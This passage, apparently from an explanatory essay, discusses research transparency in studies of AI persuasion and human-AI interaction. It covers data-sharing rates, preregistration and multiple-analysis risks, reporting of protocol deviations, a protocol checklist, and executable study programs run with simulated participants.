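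Estimates of how many researchers share data depend on what counts as sharing. In *Transparency of CHI Research Artifacts*, a survey of CHI authors from 2018 and 2019, around 40% of respondents reported sharing some data and 21% reported sharing raw data. These figures may be too high, because people who share data may be more willing to answer a survey about it. *Towards Sustainable Research Data Management in Human-Computer Interaction* (2023) searched CHI papers for terms such as "osf.io" (a public archive), "preregistration" and "source code". The share of papers with at least one match rose from 12% in 2016 to 20% in 2019, but a paper can mention source code without sharing any. In a neighbouring field, *A Systematic Review on Reproducibility in Child-Robot Interaction* (2023) found that 8% of 296 papers gave full access to their data and 83% gave none.

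Preregistration was even rarer. A review cited by Salehzadeh Niksirat and colleagues found only 32 preregistered papers at CHI from 2018 to 2021. The conference published 1,368 papers in the first two of those years, so the rate over all four was below 2.4%. The rate among experiments was higher, because many CHI papers describe a design or a set of interviews and have no hypothesis to register. All these counts cover human-computer interaction as a whole and stop at 2022, before most of the research on chatbots. They can't establish how many of today's AI persuasion experiments are preregistered, though the prominent ones often are.

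Some researchers have good reasons to withhold data. In the CHI survey, authors worried about sensitive material and about participants who had never agreed to its release. In *Embracing Transparency* (2024), a study of early-career researchers, one participant in industry had not shared data because the employer would not allow it. To protect participants' privacy, Hackenburg and colleagues have published the aggregated data and the analysis code but not the conversations. Another team can recalculate how far opinions moved, but it would need special access to the conversations to recount the AI's claims or recheck their accuracy.

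### What preregistration can and cannot prevent

Preregistration stops researchers from choosing an analysis because they like its result, or at least makes it visible when they do. Suppose an AI has no effect, and a team tries *m* independent analyses, each with the usual 5% chance of a false positive. The chance that at least one is significant is

$$1 - 0.95^m$$

which is 23% for five analyses and 40% for ten. Real analyses of the same data overlap, so the increase is usually smaller, but it doesn't take any dishonesty. A team that drops inattentive participants, switches to a clearer outcome question and looks separately at frequent AI users may have a respectable reason for each step.

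AI adds to the choices a researcher can make. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, simulated 2,430 reasonable ways to test whether language models show anchoring, the tendency for an arbitrary starting number to pull an estimate towards it. The versions differed in the model, prompt, questions and treatment of extreme answers, among other things. Depending on the version, the models showed strong anchoring, none, or the reverse. A researcher could pick three models that agreed and present them as proof that the finding was robust. Vaccaro therefore recommends that a team list every model in advance and report the results for all of them.

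Horton and colleagues have argued that preregistration is pointless for experiments on AI models, which can cost a dollar and take 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that such quick, cheap experiments make preregistration more necessary, because researchers can run many versions and report only one. In experiments with people, participants are expensive, but a team can still try out hundreds of prompts cheaply before recruiting anyone. If the team then tests the best prompt on new participants, the search doesn't raise the final experiment's false-positive rate, but the result applies to an unusually good prompt.

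Vaccaro also cites evidence that preregistered studies report smaller effects and more null results than other studies. We would expect this if preregistration works, but the studies were not randomly assigned to be preregistered, and researchers who preregister may be more careful in other ways.

A registered report goes further than preregistration because reviewers assess the plan before data collection, and the journal agrees in principle to publish the study whatever the result. This removes much of the selection that causes the winner's curse. Salehzadeh Niksirat and colleagues found that more than 300 journals offered the format by January 2023, none of them in human-computer interaction.

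A preregistered plan can set the rules for excluding participants before anyone knows how the exclusions affect the result, but it can't improve a poor sample. It also can't keep a model available, as Jones and colleagues found when they lost access to GPT-4.5.

Preregistration also does not remove demand effects. Some of the total effect in the nineteen-model experiments may be compliance, but comparisons between instructions or models are probably less affected, because both groups had just heard an AI argue for a position.

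### How to report a change of plan

Plans often have to change, and a good report lets readers see whether a change affected the result. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat et al., 2025) describes an experiment in which 106 freelancers judged GPT-4's answers to difficult questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. The answers were right 75% of the time. Participants researched each question online for about 20 minutes, and half also received a list, written by GPT-4, of things to look up to help them check its answer.

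The researchers registered two recruitment waves of 70 and 36 people. Some people in the first wave dropped out, so the final numbers were 67 and 39. The researchers also decided their instructions and incentives had been inadequate, and changed both for the second wave.

| | Wave 1 | Wave 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic pay | $17.50 per question | $17.50 per question, plus $20 for reading the guidelines |
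| Bonus | $100 for explaining their reasoning | $15 for each correct answer |
| Explanation of reasoning | Optional | Required |
| If they finished early | Spend the remaining time checking the AI's other claims | No such request |
| Accuracy with the list | 72% | 75% |
| Accuracy without the list | 74% | 74% |
| *p* value for the difference | .027 | .54 |

Recchia and colleagues describe these changes in a separate section and give the results for each wave and for both together. The registered test included all participants and found no significant difference in accuracy (73% with the list and 74% without, *p* = .19). If they had reported only the first wave, readers would have concluded that the AI's help made people less accurate.

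It isn't clear whether the new incentives fixed the problem. If the groups within each wave were about equal in size, the difference between the waves has a *z* of between 1.4 and 1.8 on the three main measures, which is below the usual threshold for significance. The second wave was also small, and a secondary analysis that the team had registered found that people with the list improved slightly less (*p* = .010).

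Their first experiment had a different design and deviated from its registered plan in a different way. The plan contained logical errors, which the researchers corrected and explained in an appendix. Some of the planned statistical models were also too complicated for the data and failed to produce reliable estimates, so the researchers reported simpler versions alongside them. The conclusions were the same with either version.

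### What a shared protocol should contain

A preregistration can be short because its purpose is to commit researchers to a hypothesis and an analysis, but a protocol needs enough detail for researchers who weren't involved to run the study. Vaccaro provides a detailed template for experiments in which AI models are the participants. A study of people using AI needs the same information about the model and much more about the people. The table combines both kinds of information and takes most of its examples from the nineteen-model experiments.

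| Item | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The people, models and topics it is meant to cover | British adults discussing political issues |
| Model | Exact version, provider and dates of use, or the exact file for an open model | GPT-4o of 6 August 2024 |
| Settings | Randomness, length limits, time limits and retries | The company's defaults, with their values written down |
| Prompts | Every word the model receives, and how software inserts participants' answers | The full text of eight persuasion strategies |
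| Additions to the model | Any extra training, and any rule for choosing replies | A reward model that picks from 12 drafts |
| Conversation | Length, appearance, delays, and whether participants can paste text | Two to ten turns |
| Participants | Platform, eligibility, pay, what they learn about the AI, and whether they can take part twice | Fluent English speakers in the UK who pass a writing test |
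| Groups | The chance of being in each group, and exactly what the control group does | A static message for some participants |
| Questions | Wording, order and timing, including follow-ups | The same ratings before and after, and again a month later |
| Model failures | What happens if the model refuses or argues for the wrong side | Keep everyone in their assigned group and report how often it happened |
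| Missing answers | Rules for exclusions and dropouts | Check the result assuming that dropouts kept their first opinion |
| Analysis | The main outcome, the test and the code, with planned and exploratory analyses kept apart | One line through all the models |
| Pilots | Prompts and models that the team tried beforehand | Fifteen prompts tested before the final one |
| Records | Where the data, code and conversations are, and who can see them | Public data and code, restricted conversations |

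The entry on model failures matters because a newer model may not do what the old one did, a problem that older psychology experiments with printed materials didn't have. GPT-5.2, for example, argued against the conspiracy theories it was instructed to promote. If the protocol describes how to recognise a failure, a replication team can notice the problem in a pilot.

The entry on missing answers matters even when few participants drop out. In the nineteen-model experiments, between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants dropped out after learning which group they were in, with some signs that the rate differed between groups. Hackenburg and colleagues repeated their analyses assuming that these people had not changed their minds, and the main results held.

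Checklists such as GUIDE-LLM cover much of the information about models and prompts. Researchers usually fill them in when they write the paper, when a missing detail may be impossible to recover. For example, if nobody recorded a model's default temperature in March, the provider may have changed it by December. Researchers can avoid this problem by making the checklist part of the study plan.

### Studies stored as programs

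A study can be hard to repeat even when its paper has plenty of supplementary material, because the order of the tasks may be in one file and the wording of the questions in another. In *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (November 2026), Liu, Shang and colleagues proposed storing a study as a program that runs from start to finish. Their system, HumanStudyProgram, uses two basic commands for everything that involves a participant. "Show" presents information, and "Ask" poses a question and collects the answer. Ordinary code handles the rest, such as assigning people to groups or repeating a round.

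An AI first reads the paper and its supplementary files and sorts their contents into materials, participants, procedure, responses and analysis. It links each detail to its source and flags anything missing, unclear or contradictory. After a researcher corrects and approves this description, the system turns it into code and runs the study on "silicon participants", which are language models simulating people.

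Twelve social scientists each tried the system on a published study they knew well, and all of them got a working program. They reviewed 98 flagged problems, about eight per study. Some of these may have been the AI's misreadings, but the number suggests that a replicator who relies on the published record has to make many small decisions, such as Lee's choice of a pump rate for the milk plant, that the original team made differently or never wrote down.

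Researchers have long used tools such as oTree to write experiments as code and run them with people. Liu, Shang and colleagues add a way to recover the program from a paper whose authors never shared one. A simulated run can then reveal a misplaced question or an analysis that crashes, at almost no cost and before the study takes up any real participant's time.

A simulated run can't show whether people would respond as they did in the original study. Liu, Shang and colleagues say that simulated runs do not replace human evidence for claims about people, and the twelve social scientists made the same point. Simulated answers vary with the model, the character it is told to play, the wording of the prompt and the order of the options. Simulation suits persuasion studies especially badly because both the persuader and the participant would be language models. Researchers try to prevent this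 same situation when they stop crowdworkers from pasting in answers from a chatbot.

A stored program also doesn't include the chatbot being studied. If the code calls the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, it will stop working in January, when OpenAI shuts that model down, unless someone substitutes another model. The code would at least show exactly where the substitution was made, and the rest of the program would stay the same.
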